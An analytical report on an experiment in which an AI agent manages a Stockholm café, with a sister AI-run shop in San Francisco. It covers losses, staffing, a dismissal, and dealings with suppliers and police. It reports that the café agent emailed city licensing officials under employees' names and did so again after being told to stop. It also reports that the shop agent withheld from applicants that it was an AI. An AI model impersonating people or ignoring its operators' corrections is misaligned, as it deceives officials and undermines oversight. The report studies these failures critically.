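Having no buns costs the café even more if people who came for one leave without a coffee, as the lunchtime customers in Kenh14's account seem to have done. Suppose each of them would also have bought a coffee that earns the café 30 kronor. With 10 buns, the café serves 7.6 of these customers on an average day and earns another 228 kronor from their coffee. Without buns, it gives up a total of 382 kronor a day.

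Mona's decision may still have been right. If demand had already fallen to between 0 and 4 buns a day, the best order under the same rule would be 3, for an expected profit of 27 kronor. If a bakery charged as much for delivery as the disposables supplier, roughly 100 kronor an order, that profit would become a loss, and Mona would be right to stop unless the buns also brought in enough coffee sales. The real café may have been close to this point in November, when it had fewer than ten purchases a day. But nobody can tell from the November figures whether demand was too low to justify ordering food or the lack of food was keeping customers away.

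### Why an empty counter teaches the agent nothing

Mona would have trouble finding out which it was, because it learns about demand mainly from sales, which cannot exceed stock. If customers want 12 buns and the café has 10, the till records 10. Selling out is at least a hint to order more. But if the café has no buns, the till records zero whether forty people wanted a bun or nobody did.

Orders can shrink in this way even if the manager never decides to stop buying. Suppose the manager of the invented café first orders 8 buns, and from then on orders the average number sold, rounded down. With 8 buns, average sales are 6.8, so the next order is 6. With 6 buns, average sales are 5.6, so the manager orders 5, and then 4. Orders stop falling at 4 only because customers in the example always want at least 4 buns. In a real café, where on some days nobody wants a bun, orders could fall to zero,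 and each reduction would look reasonable from the sales record.

A barista could tell Mona in one message what the sales record leaves out, and Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona usually sides with the staff on small matters. Kenh14 does not mention whether Ali told Mona about the people who walked out. The customers had little way to tell Mona themselves, because the telephone on the wall only gave them the opening hours.

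Mona could also have tested demand by buying a few buns. At the invented prices, the café would lose at most 420 kronor on four buns a day for a week.

### Would a human beginner make these mistakes?

A person running a café for the first time would probably make several of these mistakes. Beginners have no sales history, so they buy too much bread one week and too little the next. They misread pack sizes and order far too many napkins. Most would miss a wholesaler's deadline once or twice, but five times in the café's first weeks would be a lot for someone who had to tell customers there were no sandwiches.

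Someone ordering eggs from an office abroad, for a kitchen they had never visited, might also have missed that it had no stove, though a beginner who had stood in the kitchen would have noticed. A person who had been warned about eggs and microwaves would be less likely to suggest using the high-speed oven instead. Very few people would put canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich, and hardly anyone would place ten orders with the same firm in two days while paying for each delivery.

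Many new café managers would also cut the pastry order after throwing away a tray of buns, and some would cut it too far. But they would be at the counter the next day to see a customer ask for a bun and leave. According to Kenh14, Mona's baristas had seen this happen since the summer, and in November Mona still had not ordered any buns.

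## Does the café make money?

Andon Café loses money. When Nextgov/FCW visited in the first half of June, the wall screen showed 18,486 kronor left of the initial 300,000, and the balance had fallen by 715 kronor that morning. It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from opening the café rather than running it, because the published figures are few and come in two currencies.

| Period in 2026 | Reported figure | Source |
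|---|---|---|
| First week, from about 18 April | 50 to 80 customers a day | Newsbeast; Qahwa World |
| First two weeks | About 44,000 kronor in sales | PYMNTS |
| Mid-April to early May | Over $5,700 in sales; under $5,000 left of a budget above $21,000 | Associated Press |
| 15 March to early June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | Nextgov/FCW |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days; token costs match or exceed the day's revenue on many of them | Tuutti |

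The table has no sales figures between May and November. An InternetUA article from 3 November still presented the May figures as current.

PYMNTS converts 44,000 kronor to $4,659, or about 9.4 kronor to the dollar, and the sums below use that rate.

### "Boomed" or "out of business"?

On 12 May, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS reported in a headline that business had "boomed". Their figures can both be right, because PYMNTS looked at the money coming in and Landymore at the money left. The café's sales were 44,000 kronor in two weeks, or about 3,140 a day. That is a good start for a small café with a hard-to-find entrance, but the figure doesn't include the café's costs.

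The sales total may also overstate the café's ordinary trade. Besides the $952 sale of 300 coffees, PYMNTS reports that a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these deals brought in about 12,000 kronor, more than a quarter of the total if Andon Labs included them. The café had received about 30 kronor for each of the 300 coffees and still had to make them.

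It is unclear whether sales were slowing by the time the headlines appeared. The Associated Press total is about $1,040 higher than the PYMNTS total and covers four to ten more days, depending on whether it dates from the reporter's visit or from publication. Sales over those extra days therefore averaged $104 to $260 a day, compared with $333 in the first two weeks. Without the two deals, however, the earlier average was only about $242, so there may have been no decline.

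Reporters also disagreed about where the money had gone. Fresh Cup attributes the whole $16,000 missing from the original budget to start-up costs, while Landymore blames "needless supplies". The Associated Press says only that one-time set-up took much of the cash. Landymore's explanation seems unlikely given the size of the purchases. Even if every napkin and glove cost one krona, which is probably too high for wholesale goods, all 9,000 would come to about $960, or 6% of the $16,000.

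### Set-up costs and running losses

The Associated Press does not make clear whether the remaining $5,000 includes the money from sales. The café started with $21,000 and took in another $5,700, so if the sales money is included, it had spent more than $21,700. If Andon Labs kept the sales money separate, the café had spent more than $16,000.

The balance probably includes sales, because the Oman Observer reports that the café's screen updates it in real time. If so, by June the café had spent more than the 281,514 kronor that Nextgov/FCW calls the café's loss. Adding only the sales known by May to that figure brings the spending to about 335,000 kronor.

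The largest known set-up payment is the $13,000 deposit, which could account for up to 60% of the spending by early May. Landlords normally return a deposit at the end of a lease. If this was a rental deposit and it came out of Mona's budget, about 122,000 kronor of the apparent loss in June was money the company could expect back, and the real loss was nearer 159,000 kronor.

The two starting sums differ: the Associated Press reported $21,000, or about 200,000 kronor, while the screen in June showed 300,000. Andon Labs may have added 100,000 kronor between the two visits, although no source reports it. If it did, the café lost up to about 129,000 kronor in the three to six weeks between them, or roughly 3,200 to 6,100 a day. If the budget was always 300,000, the café lost at most 29,000 kronor, or about 700 to 1,400 a day. Most of the set-up was over by then, so these ranges are the best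 available estimate of what it cost to keep the café open.

The café's financial figures may leave out important costs. Andon Labs formally employs the baristas and has its own dealings with the language model providers, so it could be paying wages and token costs from another account.

At a loss of 700 kronor a day, the café's June balance would have run out by about early July. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has very likely put in more money or paid some of the bills itself. The company has other income from its main business, which is testing the safety of new AI models for leading developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. When the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked whether Mona wanted the café to make tons of money, the agent replied, "We have to make money because otherwise we cannot survive." Unlike most cafés, though, this one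 can survive without making money for as long as Andon Labs finds the experiment worth paying for.

### How many purchases the café needs

Andon Labs has not published the café's rent or wages, so a break-even sum has to rest on assumptions. Suppose the average purchase is 60 kronor and the gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for ingredients, is 70%. Each purchase then contributes 42 kronor towards the other costs. If one barista's day costs 1,200 kronor, the café needs

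1,200 / 42 = 28.6,

or 29 purchases a day, to cover that one wage. In November it had fewer than ten on most days.

The assumed 60 kronor is probably a little high. If the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first two weeks, they spent an average of 39 to 63 kronor each, even with the two special deals included. Lunch customers spend more. An open sandwich costs 95 kronor at Kafé Sisko, a museum café in Malmö, according to Moderna Museet. At that price and the same margin, 19 purchases would cover the barista's pay, so a café that sells food needs far fewer customers than one that sells only coffee.

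The wage figure is probably too low. It equals 150 kronor an hour for eight hours and excludes the social contributions that Swedish employers normally pay, about 31% of salary. With these included, the barista costs about 1,577 kronor a day and the café needs 38 purchases.

Rent and token costs raise the number further. If the deposit equals six months' rent, the rent is about 20,000 kronor a month, or roughly 700 a day. A reasonable guess for token costs is 300 kronor a day, because Tuutti reports that they are often about equal to the revenue from five purchases. The table uses the original wage of 1,200 kronor.

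| Costs to cover | Kronor a day | Purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One barista | 1,200 | 29 |
| Barista and rent | 1,900 | 46 |
| Barista, rent and tokens | 2,200 | 53 |

On these assumptions, the café only just broke even in the two weeks when business "boomed". Its sales of 3,140 kronor a day would have left about 2,200 after ingredients, just enough to pay for one barista, the rent and the tokens. Without the two special deals, it would have lost about 600 kronor a day. With a second barista on the same shift, it would have lost money even with the deals.

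In November, nine purchases a day would bring in 378 kronor after the cost of ingredients. After its other costs, the café would lose more than 1,800 kronor a day, or about 55,000 a month.

Token costs look high next to revenue in Tuutti's comparison mainly because the café sells so little. At 300 kronor a day, they would have been less than 10% of sales in the opening weeks. The bill doesn't shrink much when sales fall, because the software keeps starting Mona even when there are no customers. Even with free tokens, the café would still lose about 1,500 kronor a day.

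A separate human manager on a barista's pay would cost four times as much as the assumed token bill and raise the break-even point from 53 purchases to 74. But many small cafés avoid that wage because the owner works behind the counter and does the ordering after closing time. Compared with such an owner, Mona adds the token bill, and the café still has to pay someone to make the coffee.

### Why so few people buy anything

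The café went from at least 50 customers a day to fewer than ten purchases, a fall of about 80% or more. Bad coffee probably didn't cause the drop. A customer told the Associated Press in May that her drink was good, and the Nextgov/FCW reporter thought the same of an oat-milk latte in June.

Mona's decisions have hurt the café through waste and lost sales. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* adds that Mona signed the three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices, because Vattenfall did not ask for BankID. The café may therefore overpay for electricity until 2029. But the known waste is small next to wages and rent. The $106 in unnecessary delivery fees, for example, equals the margin on about 24 purchases. Lost sales matter more, and Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food probably cost the café far more than the surplus on Grzelczak's shelf.

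The location cannot explain the fall by itself, because the café was just as hard to find when it had 50 to 80 customers a day. Few people come across a café that is easy to miss, so many of those customers had presumably read about it and gone looking for it. Andon Labs chose the premises, but a manager who wanted more passing trade could have tried to get a bigger sign, so the effect of the location can't be fully separated from the agent's decisions.

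Fading novelty is a more likely explanation for the fall. The Associated Press found that many customers were amused to visit a business run by AI, and articles such as Farrant's advertised the café across Europe for free. But people who come to see an AI manager find an ordinary coffee shop with a screen, and they have little reason to return unless the café is also convenient or good value. By June, visitors also could not count on reaching Mona by telephone.

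The season probably had a smaller effect. Outdoor tables bring in little money in Stockholm in November, and many residents leave the city in July. But a seasonal drop of 80% would be extreme for a café with indoor seating, and the office workers who would buy lunch are back by autumn.

Any new café in Stockholm would also face strong competition, and many lose money in their first months while they build up regular customers. This could explain the early losses. It is a weaker explanation for November, because by then the café had been open for more than six months and should have had some regulars.

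Most likely, curiosity filled the café in April and the lack of food kept local people from replacing those visitors. The barista Rubel Ali said that lunchtime customers walked out, which suggests some local demand, but nobody has published a count of how many left. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop was also losing money by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That shop also had both an AI manager and novelty value, so its losses don't show which matters more.

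### How Andon Labs could separate the causes

Andon Labs has no human-run café for comparison, but it could give a person Mona's job every other month while keeping the same baristas, prices and budget. If sales rose whenever the person took over and fell when Mona returned, the agent's decisions would be the likely cause. Customers should not know who is in charge, since some come because of the AI.

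Andon Labs could test the location by putting up a large sign for two weeks, and separately test the menu by guaranteeing fresh food for another two. At ten purchases a day, the café would make about 140 sales in two weeks, and chance alone would typically move that total by about a dozen in either direction. A sign that brought in five more customers a day would add 70 sales, easily enough to notice. Sales at nearby cafés over the same weeks would show how much of any change was seasonal.

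The company could begin by checking its till records, which it presumably has. If daily sales collapsed in late May, soon after the press coverage, fading novelty is a better explanation for the decline than the lack of pastries. The reverse is true if sales held up until the pastries disappeared in the summer.

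## What is it like to work for the agent?

In late April, less than two weeks after the café opened, Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP and Euronews that he found Mona pleasant to work for, but he complained that it messaged him at night. Few other workers have spoken publicly. Most of the evidence about working for an AI manager for longer comes from Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna has the same role as Mona. A worker there lost their job in August.

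### The advertisement and the interview

Grzelczak first thought Mona's job advertisement of 1 April was a joke. An ordinary barista vacancy would not look like a joke even on that date, so the advertisement probably said that the manager was an AI. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona. AFP's report does not describe how Mona introduced itself.

Luna told its applicants less. Its job posting drew more than 100 applications by its own count, according to *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, NBC News Clone's reprint of an NBC News report on the shop's opening in April. Luna rejected many immediately, including those from students looking for part-time work. It interviewed about 20 people on Google Meet with its camera off, and told them it was an AI only if they asked. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, Luna replied that AI management was "not something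 I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

That is a reason to tell applicants. If the fact would put good people off, it matters to them, and they should know it before they spend time applying. Several applicants were wary of the interview, and one could not understand why Luna would not show its face. Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, had been suspicious of the posting because he had seen many AI scams on Indeed. He came away impressed and "a little jarred". Andon Labs knew about Luna's choice, since an employee had questioned it, and could have told the agent to identify itself at the start of every call.

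Applicants may not mind an AI interviewer if they know about it. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions in that experiment, whereas Mona and Luna also chose whom to hire. The result is therefore better evidence for using an AI voice in an interview like Grzelczak's than for letting an AI choose staff.

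### Pay

Grzelczak says his pay is good, but AFP gives no figure to compare with pay at other Stockholm cafés. In San Francisco, the only benefit in Luna's first offer was a discount on the shop's merchandise. The offer didn't include health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer.

Success reports that Luna also paid women $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. There is little evidence for this serious claim. NBC's report from the opening does not mention a pay gap, and Johnson might have earned more because he was store lead. Nobody can tell whether Luna paid women less for the same work without knowing which jobs the figures refer to.

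### A manager on Slack

Like Mona, Luna manages its staff through Slack, in messages that are sometimes cheerful. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes one that began "WOW on the tees selling out!" and asked for a photograph of the shop "whenever there's a natural moment". Luna also decided on a whim not to staff the shop as planned over a busy weekend, then changed its mind after talking to the team.

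Grzelczak likes being able to argue with his manager this way. He told Euronews, in remarks translated by Dagens PS, that Mona is a surprisingly good boss, that it is communicative, and that working for Mona is much nicer than working at the other cafés he has known. His wall of shame suggests he means it, because few baristas would show customers their manager's worst purchases if they feared for their jobs.

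His praise may also mean that his earlier managers were poor. A Fortune article about workers who would like an AI boss quotes a commentator named Morgan, who sees the wish as a sign of "unfairness, confusion, and toxicity at work". If Morgan is right, an agent can compare well with human managers just by being polite and willing to listen.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes unnamed Andon Market employees who found it "nauseating" and "disgusting" to report to an algorithm, but it doesn't describe what they were reacting to. Johnson told NBC that working for Luna was "not that bad, at least not yet". According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, employees and Andon Labs describe the AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". That description fits the named workers' accounts better than the unnamed employees' comments do.

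### Nights, leave and expenses

Grzelczak told AFP that Mona does not respect his right to disconnect from work at all. This is probably because Mona also works at night. If the agent finds at 3 a.m. that it needs a stock count, it has no reason to wait until morning to ask for one unless its instructions tell it to. A barista can silence the phone but may then miss an important message, such as a warning that a delivery will arrive at 5 a.m.

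Luna has shown the same disregard for people's free time. It booked an internet installation at the shop for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without checking whether Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, was free, and told her only the day before that she had to be there.

In response to Grzelczak's complaints, Hanna Petersson told AFP that examining such issues was part of the experiment. That explains why Andon Labs wanted to see whether Mona would message staff at night, but it is a weaker reason for letting the messages continue. The barista needed to sleep, and after a few nights the company already knew that Mona would send them.

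Mona also forgets Grzelczak's holiday requests, though it seems willing to grant them. TechFeed's Japanese summary of an August article in The Decoder, a technology outlet, reports that Mona and Luna had approved all 26 requests for time off that they received. An agent can approve a request in one message, but to honour it, the agent has to find the record again weeks later, when it plans the rota or needs someone to meet a delivery. Baristas therefore cannot rely on Mona's approval alone when they book a trip.

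Luna's approvals sometimes caused problems too. According to The Hustle, it granted days off even when that meant closing the shop. TechFeed reports that it also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. An agent that approves each request separately can easily overlook the combined effect of its approvals, such as a shop with nobody to staff it or an employee who works every day.

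Grzelczak complains that Mona regularly asks him to buy things for the café with his own money. AFP does not report how quickly he is repaid, or whether he always is. Even if he is repaid promptly, he is lending money to his employer, and a worker with little savings may find that hard to do or to refuse. Luna, by contrast, offered to lend money to an employee.

A company card would spare the café's baristas these loans, but purchases on it would need some checking. At Andon Market, the worker who later lost their job had used the company card to buy themselves snacks.

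### Being watched

Luna can examine still images from a security camera in the shop. In April it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Lukas Petersson told NBC. NBC News Clone does not report that Andon Labs withdrew the rules or the camera access, so the company seems to have treated the episode as a research finding rather than a problem to correct.

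The agent may also hear some of what people say in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a note on Luna's touchscreen showing that the agent had noticed a reporter's presence from a conversation. A customer, Elliot Lee, concluded that it was "listening to us". It is unclear whether the microphone is always on or works only while somebody is dealing with Luna. This matters more to staff than to customers because staff spend whole shifts in the shop.

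OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classifies the surveillance as a direct harm to workers' rights and conditions. An AI system wrote the summary, and the known evidence is narrower than the title suggests, since NBC describes only one occasion when Luna acted on what the camera showed. That occasion is still worrying, because Luna made a rule for everyone after one quiet hour, when a human manager in the shop might have seen that there were no customers to serve and let the matter go.

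### The dismissal at Andon Market

Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna answered questions from readers of the online forum Hacker News in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that it could "technically" dismiss staff, but would not do so lightly and would first work with anyone whose performance became a problem. It was later far more lenient than that with a worker who was often late.

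Under the attendance policy in Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). According to TechFeed, Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired a worker. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and, on one of them, opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone.

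At that rate, a worker would be late for the third time after about four shifts. Luna should therefore have considered a written warning very early, unless it had excused the lateness. But it recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The worker also ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. That explains why Luna didn't apply the three-arrival rule, but not why it didn't record most of the late arrivals.

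The company eventually told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy but still did not recommend dismissal. TechFeed reports that Luna proposed a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes a formal one. An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that the worker had already received warnings. Luna only then compared the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

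Reports differ on the earlier warnings. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, writes that Luna had spent months giving increasingly strong warnings and arranging extra training. But TechFeed reports that Mona and Luna had let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. That count may date from before the warnings began. In any case, Luna had to learn about the warnings from a person, so either people had given them or Luna had lost track of its own.

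### Who decided?

Andon Labs announced the case on 14 August as the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". In the same post, the company admits that it had to remind Luna to act. This weakens the claim considerably, because the worker would probably have kept the job longer without the reminder.

Andon Labs raised the question of dismissal, supplied a missing fact when Luna proposed something milder, and made the final choice between dismissal and the improvement plan. It also hinted at the answer by asking about the "right fit". Language models tend to go along with the people they talk to, so Luna's recommendation may partly reflect what Andon Labs seemed to want. Luna did contribute the policy and a reasoned case for dismissal, but in an ordinary company people would say that the owners decided on a manager's advice.

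The case also shows that Andon Labs intervenes more than it has suggested. Ynetnews, citing Time magazine, reports that people step in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But the company stepped in twice when the AI was too patient with a late employee, which was neither illegal nor unethical.

Workers care who makes such a decision. In an online experiment reported in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge management decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They found the two about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating work. The participants read about imaginary workplaces, years before agents such as Luna existed, but their answers suggest that a barista who accepts a rota from Mona might object to Mona's judgement of their performance.

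### Would another model have been stricter?

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven language models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. More capable models generally recommended it more consistently. The company later tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

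Three runs are too few to say much about any one model, since a model that recommended dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. The replays also provide little evidence about Luna's failure to look up its own policy, which let the problem grow. A model that answers firmly when asked about dismissal might never raise the subject itself.

Sources disagree about which model runs Luna. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was running the shop in April. Andon Labs may have switched models since then, as it did at the café.

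Lukas Petersson said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", according to an article from the business magazine Inc. reprinted in The Star. He does not think the case shows that AI is harsher than people, but he worries about the future because developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". The replays are weak evidence for that worry, since a model can recommend dismissing someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts without being ruthless. A better test would ask the models whether to dismiss a worker who did not deserve it but whose departure would save money.

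Luna was just as lenient when it looked for a replacement. One applicant's record contained several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which Luna read as broad experience. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's behaviour, they advised checking references first in 18 of 21 runs. Luna failed to reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring the applicant anyway, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job.

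Such leniency can be unfair to other staff, who may have to cover for someone who is always late. They might reasonably ask why one person's phone use led to a new rule when 11 late arrivals went unrecorded. Leniency can also hurt the late worker. According to The Hustle, Luna answered reports of lateness with "no worries", and a worker who reads that every week has little reason to expect those late arrivals to count towards dismissal later.

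### How far two small workplaces can stand for others

Working for Mona or Luna is probably easier than working for an AI manager in an ordinary company would be. Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay, and Johnson told Axios that the shop's rent and running costs were covered for three years, so neither manager has to cut wages to keep the business open. Journalists also visit both places, which gives the company a strong reason to treat its workers well.

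The staff are unusual too, because they chose to work for an AI. Johnson and Grzelczak both accepted a job after talking to one, while people who dislike the idea could turn down the job or never apply. Employees of a company that replaced its existing managers with agents would not have made that choice. They might also have nobody like Andon Labs' staff to turn to when the agent forgot their holiday.

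Night messages and forgotten leave would probably occur in other workplaces too, because they come from the way the agents work and guaranteed pay does not prevent them. When there are only two baristas, a colleague can remind Mona that Grzelczak is away next week. A manager of 200 people would have far more promises to track, and the staff would know less about one another's plans.

The facts of the Andon Market dismissal were fairly clear because the worker had been late for most shifts. A harder case would arise if Mona approved a barista's week of leave, forgot about it, and recorded five unexcused absences. The barista could show Mona the old Slack message approving the leave. But if Mona never asked about the absences, the barista would have to find out about them before anyone acted on them.

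## How does the agent treat customers, suppliers and officials?

People outside Andon Labs have less protection from Mona's mistakes than the baristas do. The company guarantees the baristas' pay, and they can argue with Mona on Slack. A customer, a wholesaler's clerk or a police officer deals with Mona by phone or email, and may not know that it is an AI.

### Customers

Customers can learn from the wall screen inside the café that an AI manages it. According to Nova News, the screen shows a description of the experiment as well as the café's balance. Nothing outside mentions the AI, and Business Today (2026) wrote in April that most customers leave without knowing that the manager is not human. That may be an exaggeration, since the Associated Press met customers in May who were amused by the idea of an AI manager.

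Having an AI manager makes little difference to customers who only want a latte, because a person makes the drink. It affects customers who deal with the manager, Mona, directly more, because Mona may confidently give them a wrong answer or forget a promise.

Andon Labs put a telephone on the wall so that customers could talk to Mona. Mona could explain a price or listen to a complaint, but only a barista could replace a bad drink. By the time Nextgov/FCW visited in June, the telephone was no longer reliable.

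Customers can also email Mona, but the reply may come too late to help. If Mona starts work every 30 minutes and answers each message as soon as she does, a message waits 15 minutes on average. A customer who stays for 20 minutes would get an answer before leaving about two times in three. A 15-minute wait is short for a question about hiring the room, but too long for a customer at the counter asking whether a sandwich contains nuts.

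Mona's answers are pleasant when it does reply. In June, the reporter asked Mona, through the barista Kajetan Grzelczak, about its goals for the café. Mona described a warm neighbourhood place with friendly service and fresh food, which people would visit for the novelty of an AI manager but which would still feel human. Most of the menu was unavailable that day. A language model can write a welcoming reply even if the business can't deliver what the reply describes, so the reply is poor evidence of how the café treats its customers.

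Mona's deals with customers are better evidence. Customers have talked other AI shopkeepers into giving goods away, but Mona's two known deals both brought in money. The customer who bought 300 coffees received QR codes to hand out, each worth one drink, according to PYMNTS. The café still has to honour any unused codes, and PYMNTS mentions no expiry date. If the experiment ended early, people with unused codes would lose their coffee.

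The other deal may have gone wrong already. By early May, Mona had agreed to name a pastry after a start-up for three months, so the deal probably ran until about the end of July. If Mona stopped ordering pastries before then, the start-up paid for advertising on a pastry nobody could buy. No report mentions a complaint or refund.

### The event for 150 people

Reports conflict about whether an event for 150 people was real. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona booked the event but failed to tell the staff. InternetUA reports that Mona warned a barista to expect 150 people at an event that nobody had planned.

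The Nextgov/FCW version is better supported because its reporter visited the café and talked to Grzelczak, although the article does not quote him on this point. InternetUA republished an article from another Ukrainian site, and it names no source for the story. It also reports that the café has no oven, which is wrong, and that Gemini was still running Mona in November. Both versions could come from one incident, such as an enquiry that Mona treated as a firm booking. The invented event is possible but poorly supported.

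A false warning would waste the barista's time and perhaps a large order of food. A forgotten booking would be worse for the customer, whose guests would arrive to find one or two baristas and nothing ready. Mona should probably have refused such a booking anyway, because AFP describes the café as having only a few tables. Neither article reports whether any guests came.

### Suppliers

Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails about mistaken orders, which Willison criticises, make work for the people who receive them. A clerk at the wholesaler has to read them all and work out whether they concern one order or several. If one email cancels the napkins and another only reduces the quantity, the clerk has to ask which is right. Mona may not see the question for half an hour, and by then the van may have left.

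The heading makes this worse. A clerk who takes it seriously will put other customers' orders aside to deal with the café's excess napkins. After a few such emails, the clerk may stop taking them seriously and miss one that is urgent, such as a report of spoiled ham.

These emails cost Andon Labs very little. If Mona's tokens cost 300 kronor a day, as assumed earlier, each of its 48 daily working cycles costs about 6 kronor. A clerk who costs the wholesaler 300 kronor an hour costs that much in 75 seconds. A human manager who had to phone the wholesaler to apologise would spend as much time on the mistake as the clerk, and would have a reason to check the next order more carefully.

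Suppliers can protect themselves by charging for late changes, setting a minimum order or closing the account. The disposables supplier that received ten orders in 48 hours also collected delivery fees, which may have covered its extra work. But the fees go to the company, not to the employees who deal with the problems. The driver who found the café locked at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, for example, had no say in whether to accept Mona as a customer.

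The press accounts do not report whether Mona tells suppliers that they are dealing with an AI. Suppliers who knew could ask for a person to confirm any unusually large order. An earlier Andon Labs agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices in a vending-machine simulation, according to *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Republic World's printing of the Associated Press report. No report accuses Mona of doing the same.

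Some of this burden may shrink if suppliers start using agents too. An agent could sort through five contradictory emails without tiring or getting frustrated, though someone would still have to unload the van if a cancellation came too late. InternetUA reports that Mona has begun communicating with other AI agents, but does not identify them.

### The sketch for the police

Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police returned the sketch, and Mona later obtained the permit. The passage Willison quotes does not explain who corrected the sketch or how.

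A seating plan is useful only if it shows the real pavement, including how much room the tables leave for pedestrians. Mona produced a drawing instead of asking someone to measure and photograph the pavement, probably because the form required a drawing and a language model can nearly always produce something that fits a form.

The police noticed the problem, so the mistake wasted some of their time and delayed the café. If Mona had instead invented a convincing pavement half a metre too wide, the police might have approved tables that blocked wheelchairs. Better models will probably draw more convincing sketches, so it will become more important that somebody measures the street first.

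### Emails in employees' names

The emails to the city's alcohol licensing department were more serious, because Mona misled officials about who was writing. According to PYMNTS's account of Andon Labs' May post, Mona wrote in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. The company told it to stop, but Mona did it again, using a different colleague's name.

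The first line of Mona's job advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW, so Mona did not always hide what it was. It may have disclosed this to applicants because an AI manager was a selling point for a barista job, and concealed it from officials because it seemed a disadvantage with them. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, and the reason a language model gives for an action may not be its actual cause.

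The second impersonation is harder to excuse than the first. The instruction may have dropped out of Mona's context window, or Mona may have read it too narrowly, as a ban on using one person's name. Mona may also have had the instruction in context and still prioritized a quick answer. Andon Labs could check its records to see whether the instruction was in the context window when Mona wrote the later email, but PYMNTS does not report that the company did so.

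The deception could have harmed the officials, the two employees and other applicants. A licensing department has to judge whether the people behind an application are fit to sell alcohol, so it needs to know who they are. The employees could have been held responsible for statements they had never made. And if officials do reply faster to a human name, Mona would have gained an unfair advantage over honest applicants.

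PYMNTS mentions no action by Andon Labs after the second impersonation. The press accounts do not report whether the company corrected the record with the city or blocked such emails in software. They also do not report whether the café got its alcohol licence. The Associated Press lists only the permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

Andon Labs deserves some credit for publishing the episode, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. But a post on the company's blog does not replace a correction to the people who received the emails. An official in Stockholm should be told directly that an applicant's messages came from somebody else.

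### Did these people agree to take part?

Willison finds such experiments interesting, but he thinks it is unethical to run them on real-world systems when they "steal time from people". He compares the café to AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue goals in public. One of its agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email as an "act of kindness". Willison considers the café's behaviour much worse, because Pike could just delete the email, while a supplier has to correct the order and the police have to deal with the sketch.

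Andon Labs has a reasonable case for testing agents in public. If companies are going to use such agents anyway, it is better for the public to learn about false names and invented sketches from one small café than from many businesses that don't disclose them. A simulation might also miss some failures, because it can test whether the agent asks about the pavement only if its designers thought to include it.

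The press accounts contain no reply from Andon Labs to Willison. His demand that a person approve such messages conflicts with the company's mission, which The Northern Voices quotes as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The safeguards the company describes are mainly for its workers, and Fortune's account of them mentions none for suppliers or officials.

One answer to Willison is that ordinary new businesses waste people's time too. First-time café owners send in bad sketches, miss deadlines and cancel orders, and they don't ask the police for consent before opening. Returning an incomplete application is part of an official's job. One rejected sketch is a small burden, and condemning the whole experiment because of it would be unreasonable.

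But unlike an ordinary beginner, Andon Labs had already judged its agents unready to manage businesses, and it opened the café partly to see how they would fail. It can publish a rejected sketch as a research finding, so it has less reason than an ordinary café owner to prevent the next one. Most beginners also don't write to the city under a colleague's name, and very few would do so again after their employer had told them to stop.

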